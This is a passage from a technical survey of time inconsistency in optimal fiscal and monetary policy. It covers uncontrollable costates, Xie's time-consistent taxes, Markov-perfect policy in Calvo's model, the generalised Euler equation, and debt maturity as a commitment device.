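Households in this economy consume $\rho$ times their capital net of the present value of future taxes, so the government could change their consumption today by announcing a different future tax. It has no reason to, because households value capital exactly as the government does, so the multiplier on their costate is zero at every date.

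Tesfatsion (1986), in *Time Inconsistency of Benevolent Government Economies*, proves a general version of this result. If a benevolent government can support the best technically feasible allocation at the start, it will carry out the plan. Lump-sum taxes are neither sufficient nor necessary for consistency, because the available ones may not reach that allocation, and a plan that falls short of it can still be consistent.

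### A costate that policy cannot move

The test assumes that the leader can choose $\lambda_0$ through its announcements, in which case the costate is called *controllable*. Buratto's lecture slides, *Time consistency and Stackelberg games* (2023), give two small games in which controllability depends on a single term. One can think of the players as two factories that discharge waste into the same lake.

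Each factory gains $u-u^2/2$ from discharging $u$, and the lake holds a stock of waste $x$, which grows by the sum of the two discharges. In one game, the waste costs the follower $x^2/2$ at each moment until the game ends at date $T$. The follower then discharges $1+\lambda$, where

$$\lambda_t=-\int_t^T x_s\,ds.$$

The follower discharges less now if it expects a dirtier lake later, because an extra unit of waste does more harm in a dirtier lake. The leader can therefore reduce the follower's current discharges by announcing heavy discharges of its own for later. If the leader has the same payoff as the follower, the lake starts clean, and the game lasts one unit of time, then the leader's multiplier rises from zero at the start to 0.19 halfway through. If the leader could choose again at that point, it would plan for a cleaner lake.

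In the other game, the follower's loss from the waste is $x$ instead of $x^2/2$. An extra unit of waste then does the same harm however dirty the lake is, so $\lambda_t$ is $t-T$. Because nothing the leader announces can change $\lambda_t$, the leader faces an ordinary control problem with one state, and its plan is time-consistent.

Checking whether the leader's current action appears in the follower's first-order condition is not enough to establish time consistency. *Perfect Uncontrollable Differential Games* (Cellini, Lambertini and Leitmann, 2004) uses this check and concludes that a game is uncontrollable, and its plan time-consistent, if the action is absent. But the action is also absent in QuantEcon's duopoly, where the leader clearly gains by making a new plan later. There, the leader influences the follower through the equation for how the costate changes over time.

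The same problem affects an advertising game that Cellini and colleagues call uncontrollable. The follower's costate on its own market share obeys

$$\dot\lambda=\lambda(ku+\beta+\rho)-p,$$

where $u$ is the leader's advertising, $k$ measures how many customers it takes from the follower, $\beta$ is the rate at which market share decays and $p$ is the value of a customer. If the leader plans to advertise heavily, market share is worth less to the follower today, so the follower advertises less. The leader can move the costate, and the consistency result does not follow.

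### Xie's output tax

The best-known economic example of an uncontrollable costate comes from Xie (1997), in *On Time Inconsistency*. It uses the economy with utility $\ln c+\ln g$ and output $Ak$, but replaces the lump-sum tax with a tax on output at the rate $\tau$. Each household takes public spending as given, and its costate on capital, $q$, equals $1/c$. As in Cellini and Lambertini's model, combining the equations for capital and the costate removes the tax, and the only solution that does not explode is

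$$q=\frac{1}{\rho k},\qquad c=\rho k.$$

A higher future tax makes saving less rewarding, which encourages households to consume now, but it also makes them poorer, so they consume less. With log utility, and with capital as the only source of income, the two effects cancel. Initial capital therefore fixes $q_0$ at $1/(\rho k_0)$, whatever the government announces.

The best tax now follows from a simple comparison. Suppose that the government raises $\tau$ slightly for a moment. Public spending is $\tau Ak$, so utility at that moment rises at the rate $1/\tau$. Capital is lower ever after, by a proportion $A$ for each unit of tax and time. Since private and public consumption are both proportional to capital, this lowers utility by $2A$ at every later date, with a discounted value of $2A/\rho$. The gain equals the loss when

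$$\tau=\frac{\rho}{2A}.$$

Neither side of the comparison depends on the date or the capital stock, so a government that repeats the calculation later finds the same tax, and the plan is time-consistent. With $\rho=0.04$ and $A=0.10$, the tax is 20%. Households consume 40% of output and the government spends 20%, which leaves 40% for investment. Capital grows at $A-3\rho/2$, or 4% a year.

### Why the zero condition gives the wrong answer

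Suppose that an economist overlooks the link between $q$ and $k$ and applies the usual method. The government's problem then has two states, $k$ and $q$, with multipliers $n$ and $\mu$. Its condition for the tax is

$$\tau=\frac{1}{A(nk-\mu q)}.$$

The economist sets $\mu_0$ to zero because $q_0$ seems free. Xie shows that this assumption always makes the plan time-inconsistent in his general model. If the plan were consistent, $\mu$ would have to be zero at every date. The government would then value capital as households do, and its optimality conditions would imply a zero tax. But a zero tax means no public goods, which cannot be optimal when the first unit is infinitely valuable.

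The argument is valid, but $\mu_0$ need not be zero when policy cannot move $q_0$. Xie's solution for the two multipliers shows what goes wrong in the log example. The equations determine only the combination in the tax formula, which must satisfy

$$\frac{d}{dt}(nk-\mu q)=\rho(nk-\mu q)-2,$$

and so equals $2/\rho$ at every date unless it explodes. They do not determine $nk$ and $\mu q$ separately. Since $k$ and $q$ always move together, the question of what a change in $q$ alone would be worth has no answer.

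With $\rho=0.04$, the combination is 50. If the economist sets $\mu_0$ to zero, $nk$ starts at 50, $\mu q$ starts at zero, and both fall by 1 each year.

| | $nk$ | $\mu q$ | $nk-\mu q$ | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the plan | 50 | 0 | 50 | 20% |
| Year 10, original plan continued | 40 | −10 | 50 | 20% |
| Year 10, multiplier reset to zero | 50 | 0 | 50 | 20% |

In year 10, resetting the multiplier to zero leaves the tax at 20%, so the government will not want to change its plan. The economist concluded otherwise because the multiplier was not zero before the reset. Comparing the policies as well as the multipliers would have exposed the mistake.

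The result extends beyond log utility. Xie finds that the government also cannot control $q_0$ if utility from consumption is $c^{1-\sigma}/(1-\sigma)$ and output is $Ak^\sigma$, with the same $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 in both. Households then consume $\rho k/\sigma$ under any path of taxes.

### A tax that ends on schedule

Xie's second example uses the framework of Christophe Chamley, who had imposed the zero condition in his work on capital taxation. Households now work as well as save, and their wealth $a$ consists of capital and government bonds. Their utility is $\ln(c-l)$, where $l$ is labour. The government must finance constant spending $g$ by taxing capital and labour income, and it can borrow or lend. The tax on capital income cannot exceed 100%.

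The same steps as before give $q=1/(\rho a)$, so initial wealth again determines the initial costate. The best plan never taxes labour. It taxes capital income at 100% until a date $T$ and not at all afterwards. If $r$ is the interest rate before tax and $b_0$ the initial public debt, $T$ satisfies

$$\frac{ra_0}{\rho+r}\left[1-e^{-(\rho+r)T}\right]=b_0+\frac gr.$$

For example, let $r$ be 6% and $\rho$ 4%, with no initial debt and annual spending equal to 1.8% of initial wealth. The tax then lasts 6.9 years. By then, the government has lent out an amount equal to 30% of households' initial wealth, and the interest pays for its spending forever.

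The government has no incentive to extend this lucrative tax when year 6.9 arrives. It has enough assets that it needs no more revenue, and a further tax would only reduce saving. In other models, a suitable maturity structure for public debt can remove the same kind of incentive. If the government recalculates before $T$, it chooses the same end date.

### Designing a tax that passes the test

Mino identifies what these cases have in common. Let $Z$ be the leader's whole future policy and $U(x,Z)$ the best the follower can do from state $x$. The leader's open-loop plan is consistent if

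$$U(x,Z)=\phi(x)+\psi(Z)$$

for some functions $\phi$ and $\psi$. The follower's costate is the derivative of $U$ with respect to $x$, so in this case it is $\phi'(x)$ and does not depend on policy. In Xie's log example, $\phi$ is $(\ln k)/\rho$. Future taxes lower the household's welfare, but they lower it by the same amount whether the household is rich or poor. A log-utility model of capital taxation by Kevin Lansing also belongs to this class. Mino calls the separability condition "obviously a restrictive one".

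*Time-Consistent Policies* (Karp and Lee, 2003) examines which taxes would satisfy the condition in a given economy. Karp and Lee write the tax as $b(k)\tau(t)$, where $b(k)$ is a fixed tax base and $\tau(t)$ is the rate the government announces for each date. If the base is output, $f(k)$, the tax is an ordinary income tax. They assume the government cannot reach the best possible allocation, and this assumption rules out lump-sum taxes.

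If the household's value separates into $W(k)$ and a function of time, the tax costs it $W'(k)b(k)\tau(t)$ in utility at each moment. The value can separate in this way only if $W'(k)b(k)$ is a constant, $\alpha$. The tax must therefore take the same amount of utility from a household whatever its capital. It works like a lump-sum tax measured in utility instead of money. Karp and Lee show that, under their assumptions, the government's plan is consistent if and only if

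$$U'\!\left(\frac{\rho-f'(k)}{b'(k)}\,b(k)+f(k)\right)b(k)=\alpha,$$

where the expression in the large brackets is the household's consumption.

A simple way to find such a base is to solve the problem of a household that pays no tax and set $b(k)$ equal to $\alpha/U'(c)$ at its chosen consumption. This works because the household must follow the same consumption rule under every path of tax rates, including a rate of zero forever. With log utility, the base is proportional to what an untaxed household with the same capital would consume. In Xie's economy that consumption is $\rho k$, which is proportional to output, so the output tax passes the test.

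An income tax fails the time-consistency test if output is $k^{1/3}$ and utility is logarithmic. Suppose $\rho=0.04$ and a household's capital earns a marginal return of 4%. With 1% more capital, its income would be one-third of a percent higher, but its untaxed consumption would be two-thirds of a percent higher. For small changes around this point, a time-consistent tax must therefore rise about twice as fast as income.

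Karp and Lee conclude that consistency is "more general than is widely believed". They are right if a government can design its tax base for the purpose. As they point out, the result depends on later governments being able to change only the rate $\tau(t)$ and not the base $b(k)$. In the 2000 version, they acknowledge that a government free to choose again among such policies would typically want a different one. The method therefore spares a government from committing to a whole path of tax rates, but the government must still commit to the shape of the tax base.

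### Consistency after a surprise

A time-consistent plan remains optimal as long as events go as planned. *Subgame perfection* is stronger because it requires the leader's strategy to be optimal from every possible state of the economy, including states that the plan would never produce. Books on dynamic games often call these two properties weak and strong time consistency. Fershtman (1988), in *Fixed Rules and Decision Rules*, shows that they coincide in games without state variables if strategies depend only on the date.

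In one of Xie's examples, the 20% output tax is best whatever the capital stock, so it is subgame perfect. In the other, the temporary tax on capital income is only time-consistent, because its end date depends on wealth and debt. If a disaster destroyed a quarter of households' wealth in year 3 of the numerical example, the tax would have to continue until year 8.7 instead of 6.9. With the original end date, the government's assets would be too small to pay for its spending.

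Karp and Lee derive a further condition under which the best rate is the same constant from every starting point, which makes the policy subgame perfect. If private and public consumption both give log utility, the condition implies that households consume twice as much as the government spends, whatever the production function. Xie's economy fits this pattern, since households consume 40% of output and the government spends 20%.

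Economists often deal with time inconsistency by working backwards from the last period to find a feedback rule, which is subgame perfect by construction. Fershtman warns that this may be too restrictive if only time consistency is needed, because it excludes time-consistent plans that would stop being optimal only after events that never happen when the plan is followed.

### How special the exceptions are

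For a tax whose form is given, consistency depends on a coincidence between preferences and technology. Take Xie's economy again, with a constant tax on output, but let utility from private consumption be $c^{1-\sigma}/(1-\sigma)$. Households then consume a fraction

$$\frac{\rho+(\sigma-1)A(1-\tau)}{\sigma}$$

of their capital each year. If $\sigma$ is 1, which is log utility, the fraction is 4% under any tax. If $\sigma$ is 2, it is 6% under a tax of 20% and 5.5% under a tax of 30%. The government can now change what people do today by announcing a different tax for the future, so the zero condition applies again. Xie's wider class is no more robust, because it needs the curvature of utility to match the exponent on capital. Applied models often set the exponent near one-third and $\sigma$ at 1 or more.

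Whether the optimal plan is time-consistent also depends on how public spending enters utility. Kinai (2011), in *On the Condition for Time-consistent Open-loop Taxation*, lets private and public consumption interact, so that the value of one depends on the amount of the other. In his simulations, the best open-loop tax equals the best feedback tax only when relative risk aversion is 1, where utility becomes logarithmic and the interaction disappears. The gap between the two taxes grows as risk aversion rises. His paper is a conference draft with incomplete derivations, so its numbers deserve little weight, but the direction is what one would expect, because if public spending changes how much people value their own consumption, announcements about future spending affect how much they save.

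Linear-quadratic games, which economists often use because they are easy to solve, rarely have time-consistent optimal plans. A follower whose cost is quadratic in the state cares more about an extra unit when the state is already high, as in the lake example, and this gives the leader its influence. *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Lü, Ma and Wang, 2026) still describes the version in which the leader's strategy responds to the state as "inherently time-inconsistent".

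Xie calls his examples "very special" and unlikely to be realistic. They are good evidence against imposing the zero condition without checking that policy can move the costate, but they give little support to the idea that real governments can do without commitment. In a forward-looking model with distorting taxes, it is still sensible to assume that the optimal plan is time-inconsistent unless shown otherwise.

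The exceptions matter because economists often choose log utility and linear production for convenience. A model built this way may show no benefit from commitment only because its functional forms remove the effect of expectations. Changing $\sigma$ slightly is not a sufficient check. Near the log case, the difference between the old plan and the re-optimised one is roughly proportional to $\sigma-1$, so the gain from switching is roughly proportional to $(\sigma-1)^2$. At $\sigma=1.1$ the gain would be only about a hundredth of what the same formula gives at $\sigma=2$, and a modeller could easily mistake it for numerical error.

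## Finding the best policy when promises do not bind

If the optimal plan is time-inconsistent and nothing holds the government to it, the government will not carry out the Ramsey policy, and private agents will not expect it to. The modeller instead needs to solve a problem in which each government chooses policy afresh and everyone knows that its successors will do the same.

### A game between successive governments

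Today's government cannot choose tomorrow's policy, but it can work out what its successors will do. Suppose they follow a rule that sets policy based on the current state of the economy, such as the capital stock. Today's government takes this rule as given and chooses its own best policy. In a *Markov-perfect equilibrium*, its best choice in every state is to follow the same rule, so no government has a reason to depart from it.

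A *feedback Stackelberg equilibrium* also requires each government to move before the private agents of its own period and to anticipate their response. Each government therefore leads only the agents of its own period. If there is a last period, the modeller can solve the problem backwards. The last period is an ordinary Stackelberg game for each possible state, and its solution gives each state's value to each player. The modeller adds these values to the previous period's payoffs, which makes that period a one-period Stackelberg game too, and repeats this step back to the first period.

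Martín-Herrán and Rubio, in *On Coincidence of Feedback and Global Stackelberg Equilibria*, use the term global Stackelberg equilibrium for the case where the leader instead announces a rule at the start and keeps to it. They note that it is unclear how to find the best such rule in practice, because the rule could be any function of the state. In one class of problems, however, the feedback and global equilibria are the same, so this difficulty disappears.

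Take a regulator that maximises social welfare and can tax or subsidise every action of every firm. Suppose that a firm's emissions add one for one to a stock of pollution, $x$. Let $d$ be the immediate effect of another unit of emissions on everyone else, and let $W'(x)$ and $Z'(x)$ be the values that society and the firm attach to another unit of the stock. The firm chooses the efficient level of emissions if it receives

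$$d+W'(x)-Z'(x)$$

per unit emitted. This is normally negative, so it is a tax. A regulator that sets the best rate at each moment arrives at the same formula as one that commits to a rule, since both achieve the efficient outcome. Martín-Herrán and Rubio confirm this for a supply chain and for a polluting oligopoly. The result depends on having enough instruments, which governments in most tax and monetary models do not.

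### Money growth with and without commitment

Calvo's model of money growth shows the effect of commitment in its simplest form, because the economy inherits no state that matters. In QuantEcon's version, $z_t$ is the growth rate of the money stock and $\pi_t$ is inflation. The logarithm of households' real money balances is $-\alpha\pi_t$. Together with the definition of money growth, this implies

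$$\pi_t=\frac{z_t+\alpha\pi_{t+1}}{1+\alpha}.$$

Welfare in each period is

$$u_0-u_1\alpha\pi_t-\frac{u_2}{2}\alpha^2\pi_t^2-\frac c2z_t^2.$$

The first three terms measure the usefulness of money, which is greatest when inflation is $-u_1/(u_2\alpha)$. Milton Friedman recommended deflation at this rate, assuming the government could withdraw money through nondistorting taxes. Calvo added the last term, which measures the cost of distortionary taxes.

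A committed planner can choose the path of inflation and then set money growth at $(1+\alpha)\pi_t-\alpha\pi_{t+1}$ to produce it. In every period after the first, its first-order condition is

$$\alpha u_1+\alpha^2u_2\pi_t+(1+\alpha)cz_t=\frac{\alpha}{\beta}cz_{t-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the effect on the previous period. If inflation at $t$ is lower, the planner can deliver the inflation it promised for $t-1$ while withdrawing less money at $t-1$. In period 0 there is no earlier promise, so the right-hand side is zero.

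Without commitment, each government chooses only its own $z_t$ and expects all its successors to choose $\bar z$. Inflation in its period is $(z_t+\alpha\bar z)/(1+\alpha)$. Its first-order condition is the same equation with zero on the right, so governments without commitment apply in every period a condition that the Ramsey planner applies only once. Setting $z_t$ equal to $\bar z$ after deriving this condition gives the Markov-perfect rate. The formulas for the best constant rate and the Ramsey plan's long-run rate differ from the formula for this rate only in the denominator.

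| Policy | Money growth |
|---|---|
| Markov-perfect | $-\alpha u_1/[\alpha^2u_2+(1+\alpha)c]$ |
| Best constant rate | $-\alpha u_1/[\alpha^2u_2+c]$ |
| Ramsey plan in the long run | $-\alpha u_1/[\alpha^2u_2+c-\alpha c(1-\beta)/\beta]$ |

The factor $1+\alpha$ appears in the Markov-perfect formula because a single government's withdrawal lowers current inflation only $1/(1+\alpha)$ times as much as a permanent withdrawal would. The following results use QuantEcon's values $\alpha=1$, $u_0=1$, $u_1=0.5$, $u_2=3$ and $c=2$, with a discount factor of 0.8.

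| | Money growth | Inflation | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey plan | −6.4% at first, tending to −11.1% | −8.1% at first, tending to −11.1% | 5.128 |
| Best constant rate | −10.0% | −10.0% | 5.125 |
| Markov-perfect policy | −7.1% | −7.1% | 5.115 |
| Constant money stock | 0 | 0 | 5.000 |
| Friedman's rate, with distorting taxes | −16.7% | −16.7% | 5.069 |

In the first period, the Ramsey planner withdraws less money than a government without commitment, even though both use the same condition. Because people expect larger withdrawals later, prices are already falling by 8.1%, which makes further deflation less valuable. In QuantEcon's account, the change in the withdrawal rate over time is the sign of time inconsistency. Nothing in the economy differs from one period to the next except how long ago the planner made its promises.

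Each government partly offsets what it expects its successors to do. If people expected a constant money stock from next period onward, today's government would withdraw 9.1%. If they expected withdrawals of 10%, it would withdraw only 6.4%. Today's best withdrawal rate falls linearly as the expected future rate rises, so 7.1% is the only constant rate that a government would choose when people expect its successors to choose it too. The best constant rate is time-consistent only in the sense that a later planner who also had to choose one rate forever would choose the same one.

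Welfare along the Ramsey plan falls over time but never drops below 5.123, so even at the worst point of the plan, a government prefers it to the Markov-perfect outcome. Theories of credible policy use the welfare loss from moving to that outcome as a threat.

Of the rates in the table, only the Ramsey planner's long-run deflation rate depends on the discount factor. It rises from 10.0% to 12.1% when the discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.7, because a less patient planner is more willing to accept costs later for benefits now.

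Commitment matters more when taxes are costly and money demand is sensitive to inflation. QuantEcon observes that all the rates converge as $c$ grows, but only because they all approach zero. At $c=100$, deflation under the best constant rate is 0.49%, about twice the Markov-perfect 0.25%. Governments without commitment obtain 92% of the welfare gain from the best constant rate when $\alpha=1$ and $c=2$, but only 47% when $\alpha=4$ and $c=100$, because each government then has little influence over inflation in its own period.

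### The generalised Euler equation

In an economy with capital, a government without commitment can influence its successors only by changing the capital they inherit. The economy with an income tax and public spending shows how this influence enters the first-order conditions. In that economy, households choose consumption $c$, the government spends $g$, and next period's capital is $k'$.

Suppose that later governments spend $G(k)$ when capital is $k$, and that households then consume $C(k)$. The marginal value to a household of arriving in the next period with more capital is

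$$\Phi(k')=u'(C(k'))\,R(k',G(k')),$$

where $R$ is the after-tax return on saving. Today's government chooses $g$, $c$ and $k'$ to maximise $u(c)+v(g)+\beta V(k')$, where $V$ is the value of leaving capital to governments that follow the rule. Its constraints are the resource constraint, with multiplier $n$, and the household's saving condition, $u'(c)=\beta\Phi(k')$, with multiplier $m$. The first-order conditions are

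$$u'(c)-mu''(c)=n,\qquad v'(g)=n,$$

$$n=\beta n'\left[F'(k')+1-\delta\right]+\beta m\Phi'(k').$$

In the committed plan, last period's multiplier, $m_{t-1}$, appeared in the conditions for both consumption and spending. It appears in neither condition here, because this government has no reason to consider its effect on earlier saving.

The condition for capital has gained something in exchange. The committed planner's version contained only the direct effect of capital on the return to saving, $\partial R/\partial k$. The full derivative is

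$$\Phi'(k)=u'(C)\frac{\partial R}{\partial k}+u''(C)C'(k)R+u'(C)\frac{\partial R}{\partial g}G'(k).$$

The slopes $C'(k)$ and $G'(k)$ describe how later households and governments will respond to the capital they inherit. A committed planner does not need them because it chooses later consumption and spending itself.

Eliminating the multipliers gives the *generalised Euler equation*:

$$v'(g)=\beta v'(g')\left[F'(k')+1-\delta\right]-\beta\,\frac{v'(g)-u'(c)}{u''(c)}\,\Phi'(k').$$

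The government weighs public spending now against spending next period, as a household weighs consumption at two dates. The last term adjusts for the household's response. When $v'(g)$ exceeds $u'(c)$, households save less than the government would like. Leaving them more capital next period normally makes further saving less attractive, because they will be richer, so the term reduces the benefit of investment. The benefit is smaller still if later governments would raise the tax rate in response to the extra capital.

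In *Time-Consistent Public Policy*, Klein, Krusell and Ríos-Rull (2008) derived and solved an equation of this kind for a benevolent government that balances its budget. They found that when the government can tax only labour income, public spending is lower without commitment than with it. A likely reason is that higher public spending next year leaves less for private consumption then, which encourages people to work and save more this year. A committed government counts this as a benefit because the labour tax already makes people work too little, but a government without commitment ignores it when next year arrives.

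A government that can tax only capital income does not tax it at confiscatory rates, even though existing capital cannot respond to the tax. If the government cannot store revenue, it has no reason to collect more than it wants to spend in the same period, and that spending leaves less for investment. Being free to break past promises therefore does not by itself lead to a tax of 100%.

The slopes make these problems harder to solve than Ramsey problems. In an ordinary model, the steady state solves equations in the levels of consumption, capital and spending. Here it also depends on $C'(k)$ and $G'(k)$, which the modeller doesn't know. Differentiating the equations to find these slopes introduces second derivatives, and each further differentiation introduces a higher one. One remedy is to treat derivatives above some order as zero and raise that order until the answer stops changing. Another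 is to approximate the whole rule and adjust it until the equation holds across a range of capital stocks.

There may also be more than one equilibrium, because each government's best rule depends on the rule it expects its successors to follow. With an infinite horizon, different expectations can justify different rules, including rules that jump at some level of capital. Researchers usually look for a smooth rule, or for the one that finite-horizon solutions approach as the horizon lengthens. These restrictions make the problem manageable but don't show that other equilibria are implausible.

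### Moving first within a period

A government that cannot bind its successors may still be able to bind itself for the current period by setting policy before people act. In Calvo's model, the whole gain that governments achieve without longer commitment comes from moving first in this way. If households choose their money balances without waiting for the current rate of money growth, the government takes inflation as given. Withdrawing money would then only reduce welfare, so the government keeps the money stock constant, and welfare is 5.000. If the government moves first in each period, welfare rises to 5.115.

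In the capital economy, simultaneous moves change the derivative that matters. The government takes current consumption as given, so it believes that every extra unit of public spending reduces investment by one unit. Its first-order condition becomes

$$v'(g)=\beta\left\{v'(g')\left[F'(k')+1-\delta\right]-\left[v'(g')-u'(c')\right]C'(k')\right\}.$$

The household's current saving condition no longer constrains the government, because government spending cannot change what households have decided to consume. The only slope that remains is $C'(k')$, the share of any extra capital that households will consume next period.

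With convenient functions, both versions have exact solutions. Let output be $k^a$, let capital last one period, and let utility be $\ln c+\gamma\ln g$. Households save a fraction $a\beta$ of their after-tax income whatever taxes they expect, so the Ramsey plan is time-consistent for the same reason as Xie's output tax. A government that moves first chooses the Ramsey tax rate,

$$\tau=\frac{\gamma(1-a\beta)}{1+\gamma}.$$

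With simultaneous moves, the rate is $\tau/(1+\tau)$. For $a=1/3$, $\beta=0.96$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the two rates are 22.7% and 18.5%.

When the government moves first, it knows that households will meet 68% of a tax increase by consuming less and 32% by investing less. A unit of investment is worth 50% more to the government than a unit of consumption, because households ignore the public goods that their capital will later finance. A government that thinks the whole increase will come out of investment therefore overestimates the value of the spending households give up, and taxes too little. The resulting welfare loss is equivalent to 1.2% of private consumption.

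In Ortigueira's benchmark economy, by contrast, households are worse off when the government moves first. The likely explanation is that future taxes discourage saving there, so governments without commitment tend to tax too much, and simultaneous moves partly correct this by lowering taxes. Giving the government the first move in each period therefore doesn't always bring the outcome closer to the Ramsey plan.

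Some decisions within a period may be sequential and others simultaneous. In *Feedback Stackelberg-Nash equilibria in difference games with quasi-hierarchical interactions and inequality constraints*, Mohapatra, Reddy and Zaccour (2025) give the example of a foreign firm that announces its production capacity before a local rival chooses its own. The two firms then set prices at the same time, and neither can sell more than its capacity. Such limits create the either-or conditions that complicate any leader's problem. For games with linear constraints and quadratic costs, Mohapatra and colleagues combine the conditions for all periods into one large complementarity problem, which avoids solving separately for every possible state.

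### Taking successors' actions as given

A government could instead take its successors' actions as fixed, rather than the rule that produces them. It then ignores that they might act differently if the state changed. *Deterministic Dynamic Stackelberg Games* proposes a solution of this kind, in which the leader at each date chooses one action and treats the later actions as given.

One of the paper's numerical examples is small enough to use for comparing the alternatives. A leader and a follower both want to keep a variable near zero. The variable starts at 1, and both players' actions add to it at each of three successive dates. Each player minimizes the square of its own action plus a penalty on the square of the variable. The leader's penalty is three times as heavy as the follower's before the final date and twice as heavy at the end.

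Under commitment, the leader's actions are −0.336, 0.047 and 0.063. The last two push the variable in the wrong direction, and because the follower expects them, the follower does more at the start to move the variable in the right direction. If the leader solves the problem again at the second date, it replaces the last two actions with −0.086 and 0.009.

The paper concludes that its solution is time-consistent as long as both players have followed it so far, but its definition does not guarantee this. Under that definition, when a leader considers changing its action, the follower responds as if it had expected the change since the start of the plan. Solving again at a later date moves the start, which changes the follower's response. In the example, the leader's second action is −0.124 when solved from the first date and −0.101 when solved again from the second.

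The problem disappears if the follower learns of a change only when it happens. The table uses this corrected version.

| | Leader's three actions | Follower's first action | Leader's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to a path | −0.336, 0.047, 0.063 | −0.424 | 3.34 |
| Successors' actions taken as given | −0.354, −0.099, −0.025 | −0.373 | 3.38 |
| Successors' rule taken as given (feedback Stackelberg) | −0.414, −0.108, −0.024 | −0.319 | 3.41 |

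The leader does worst in the feedback equilibrium because the follower knows that later leaders will reduce whatever remains of the variable. The follower therefore does less to reduce it, and the first leader has to make up the difference. When the follower takes later actions as fixed, it can't count on later leaders to reduce what it leaves.

The second solution's lower loss is not a reason to prefer it. If a shock moves the variable, later leaders will want to respond, so treating their actions as fixed is no longer accurate, whereas the feedback rule remains an equilibrium from any starting point. Treating actions as fixed makes most sense when there are no shocks and each government announces its action before it can observe the current state.

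### Regulating banks with and without commitment

Zaretski (2025), in *Optimal macroprudential policy with preemptive bailouts*, solves both the committed and the Markov-perfect problem for the same economy. Banks in his model take deposits from households and invest in firms. A banker could run away with a fraction of the bank's assets, so households lend only if staying in business is worth at least as much to the banker as running away. The value of staying depends on future profits, which makes the constraint forward-looking. A planner chooses lending and deposits for the whole banking system and accounts for effects on asset prices that each bank ignores.

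More lending today raises the price of capital, which increases the return on assets that banks bought last period. If banks expected this, they were worth more last period and could borrow more. A committed planner counts that benefit, while a planner without commitment instead considers how the capital and deposits it leaves behind will affect its successors' decisions. The generalised Euler equation reflects the same change, although bank regulation involves many more terms.

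The planners also differ in their power to make transfers between banks. Promising more future wealth to banks that survive, at the expense of new entrants, makes existing banks more valuable now and relaxes their borrowing constraint. Zaretski calls these transfers preemptive bailouts because they help prevent a crisis instead of covering the losses from one. The committed planner considers how its choices affect the future division of value between survivors and entrants. Without commitment, the planner can influence that division only through the capital and deposits it passes on, and otherwise takes it as given.

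In the quantitative results, the borrowing constraint binds about a tenth as often under either planner as in the unregulated economy. Commitment produces an average welfare gain of up to 0.75% of consumption. It also leads to more borrowing and lending than in the unregulated economy, so better regulation does not always mean smaller banks. The planner may need to tax or subsidise banks' borrowing and lending, depending on the state of the economy. Minimum capital requirements generally cannot replace these taxes and subsidies because they can only restrain banks.

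The committed plan is time-consistent if the borrowing constraint always binds or never does. If it always binds, the planner's five constraints determine its five choices, which leaves nothing to revise. If it never binds, the planner has no borrowing constraint to relax by changing expectations. When the constraint binds only occasionally, which is the realistic case, the plan is generally time-inconsistent. This case is also the hardest to compute. An approximation around one steady state can miss how banks behave when they expect the constraint to start binding, so Zaretski mostly uses methods that approximate the solution over the whole range of states.

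## Giving later governments reason to keep the plan

A government that cannot bind its successors can still influence what they want to do. It can leave them debts that make the original plan their best choice, or it can rely on the public to stop believing a government that departs from the plan. Some economists instead look for a plan that every later government could defend by the standard used to choose it, even though it is not the best plan from the starting date.

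### Choosing when debts fall due

Lucas and Stokey (1983), in *Optimal fiscal and monetary policy in an economy without capital*, studied a government that funds its spending by taxing labour and borrowing. It must honour its debts but may reset taxes at any date. They argued that a later government will still keep to the Ramsey plan if the one before it issued debt with the right maturities, the dates when the debt falls due.

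*Optimal Fiscal Policy without Commitment* (Debortoli, Nunes and Yared, 2021) contains an example that can be solved by hand. In each period, a household that consumes $c$ and works $n$ has utility $\ln c-n$. Each unit of labour makes one unit of goods and the government uses 0.2, so $n=c+0.2$. A unit of labour earns $1-\tau$ after tax, and households work until the utility from spending that wage, $(1-\tau)/c$, equals the disutility of the work, which is 1. This gives $1-\tau=c$, so consumption is 0.7 when the tax rate is 30%. The government's surplus, revenue minus spending, is $c(0.8-c)$.

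People will pay $\beta^tc_0/c_t$ today for a bond that delivers one unit at date $t$. They pay more if they expect to consume little at that date, because goods will then be worth more to them. Future taxes therefore affect today's interest rates. With these prices, the government's budget for the whole plan becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t(0.8-c_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\frac{b_t}{c_t},$$

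where $b_t$ is the inherited debt due at date $t$. If $\nu_0$ is the multiplier on this constraint, the planner's first-order condition is

$$\frac1{c_t}-1=\nu_0\left(1-\frac{b_t}{c_t^2}\right).$$

Suppose the government inherits a debt of 0.28, all due at once, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The best plan is a tax of 30% in the first period and 50% afterwards. The low initial tax raises first-period consumption relative to later consumption, which lowers the interest rate at which the government rolls over its debt.

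A successor may want to do the same. If the first government borrows only for one period at a time, its successor owes 0.30 immediately. The successor would then cut the tax to 30% for one period and raise it to 53% afterwards, instead of keeping it at 50%. QuantEcon's *Optimal Taxation with State-Contingent Debt* solves a version of the model with one-period debt, in which inherited debt appears directly in the planner's first-order conditions only for the first period. QuantEcon describes this as a symptom of time inconsistency.

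Lucas and Stokey's remedy is to choose the debts so that the successor's conditions hold at the original plan. Let $d_t$ be the debt due at date $t$ that the successor inherits, and $\nu_1$ the multiplier on its budget. Its first-order condition is the same as before, with $d_t$ and $\nu_1$ in place of $b_t$ and $\nu_0$. Both conditions hold at the same $c_t$ if

$$d_t=b_t+c_t(1-c_t)\left(\frac1{\nu_0}-\frac1{\nu_1}\right).$$

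The planned consumption path, the old debts and $\nu_0$ are already known. The only unknown is $\nu_1$, which the successor's budget determines. In the example, consumption is constant after the first period and no old debt remains, so the successor should owe the same amount in every period, 0.15, which is the surplus that a 50% tax produces. A successor that keeps the tax at 50% never needs to borrow or lend, so it has nothing to gain from changing interest rates.

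A consol, a bond that pays a fixed sum forever, has this flat pattern of payments. Debortoli and colleagues note that consols were the largest part of British government debt during the Industrial Revolution. In practice, public spending is uncertain, and the payments on most bonds do not vary with it. *Optimal Time-Consistent Government Debt Maturity* (Debortoli, Nunes and Yared, 2017) allows for both facts and finds that the best maturity structure for a government without commitment is still nearly flat.

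The method replaces commitment to a tax path with commitment to repay debt. This helps if default is costly and visible while a tax change is an ordinary budget decision, but it helps little if the government's promises to creditors are no more reliable than its promises to taxpayers.

### Surprise inflation

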